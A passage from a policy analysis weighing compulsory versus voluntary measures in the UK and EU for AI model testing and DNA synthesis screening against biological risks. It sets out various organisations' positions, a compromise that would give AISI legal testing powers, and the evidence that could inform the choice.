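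There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. The EU could not enforce its rules on these models until August 2026, so the figures may be weak evidence of how a real threat of fines would affect companies. Britain's market is also much smaller than the EU's, and a company that would accept an expensive test to reach the whole EU might not accept one for Britain alone. A short test with a deadline would deter companies less than an open-ended investigation.

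### Who wants compulsion, and for what

The organizations in this field rarely argue for or against legal requirements in general. CLTR, for example, supports a legal duty to screen DNA orders, mostly prefers assessment and guidelines for biological tools, and wants emergency powers over AI kept in reserve.

Halstead also wants compulsory screening, and is more doubtful that voluntary measures will work for biological tools. Hundreds of academic groups in different countries probably can't agree to follow the same rules the way a few large companies can. Halstead thinks governments will have to rely heavily on regulation if they decide that safeguards are essential, and that the riskiest tools might eventually need official approval before publication. Some developers could respond by moving to another country.

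Piers Millett of IBBIS has also called for compulsory screening, and CSER joined CLTR in asking ministers to consider regulating DNA suppliers. The disarmament researchers focus on the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets governments choose between guidance and law. The scholars who doubt the AI threat have less reason to support compulsory chatbot tests. Screening fits their argument better because it applies to physical materials rather than information.

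Two parliamentary committees have gone further than most of these groups. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws for known risks and an international convention. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI safety law and an oversight body with real powers, covering the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

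Some in the industry agree. The Star reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that outside testing should be compulsory, including for biological weapons risk. Anthropic already pays for such tests, so a law would mainly add costs for competitors that do fewer of them. That does not make Anthropic's proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine the details carefully.

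One compromise would be to give AISI a legal right to test the most capable models before release and leave every other decision to a separate regulator. Little would change for companies that already cooperate, but the regulator would fine any company that refused testing. Companies could still raise awkward questions with AISI. The likely objection is that companies would start giving AISI only what the law required. Ministers could reduce this risk by barring the regulator from using anything a company volunteered to AISI, except in an emergency.

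### Evidence that would help decide

Without revealing anything dangerous, AISI could publish each year how many models it asked to test before release, how many it received, how long it had with each, and how often companies rejected changes it advised. If companies almost always agreed to testing and usually followed the advice, a law would add little. Several refusals, or even one serious warning that a company ignored, would greatly strengthen the case for legal powers.

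For the EU, the most useful evidence would be whether the AI Office finds biological risks that companies' own reports missed, and whether companies then change their models. Repeating GovAI's comparison of release dates would also help, now that the Commission can impose fines. A large rise in European delays would support Reynolds.

Screening is the easiest of these to test. Officials could place harmless orders that should raise an alarm and count how many suppliers noticed. They would need a fair number of orders, because even if suppliers caught all of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Catching all of 300 would put it at about 1 per cent or less. If British suppliers did that well under voluntary guidance, ministers could reasonably focus on persuading other countries. If many of the test orders got through, another year of monitoring would be hard to justify.
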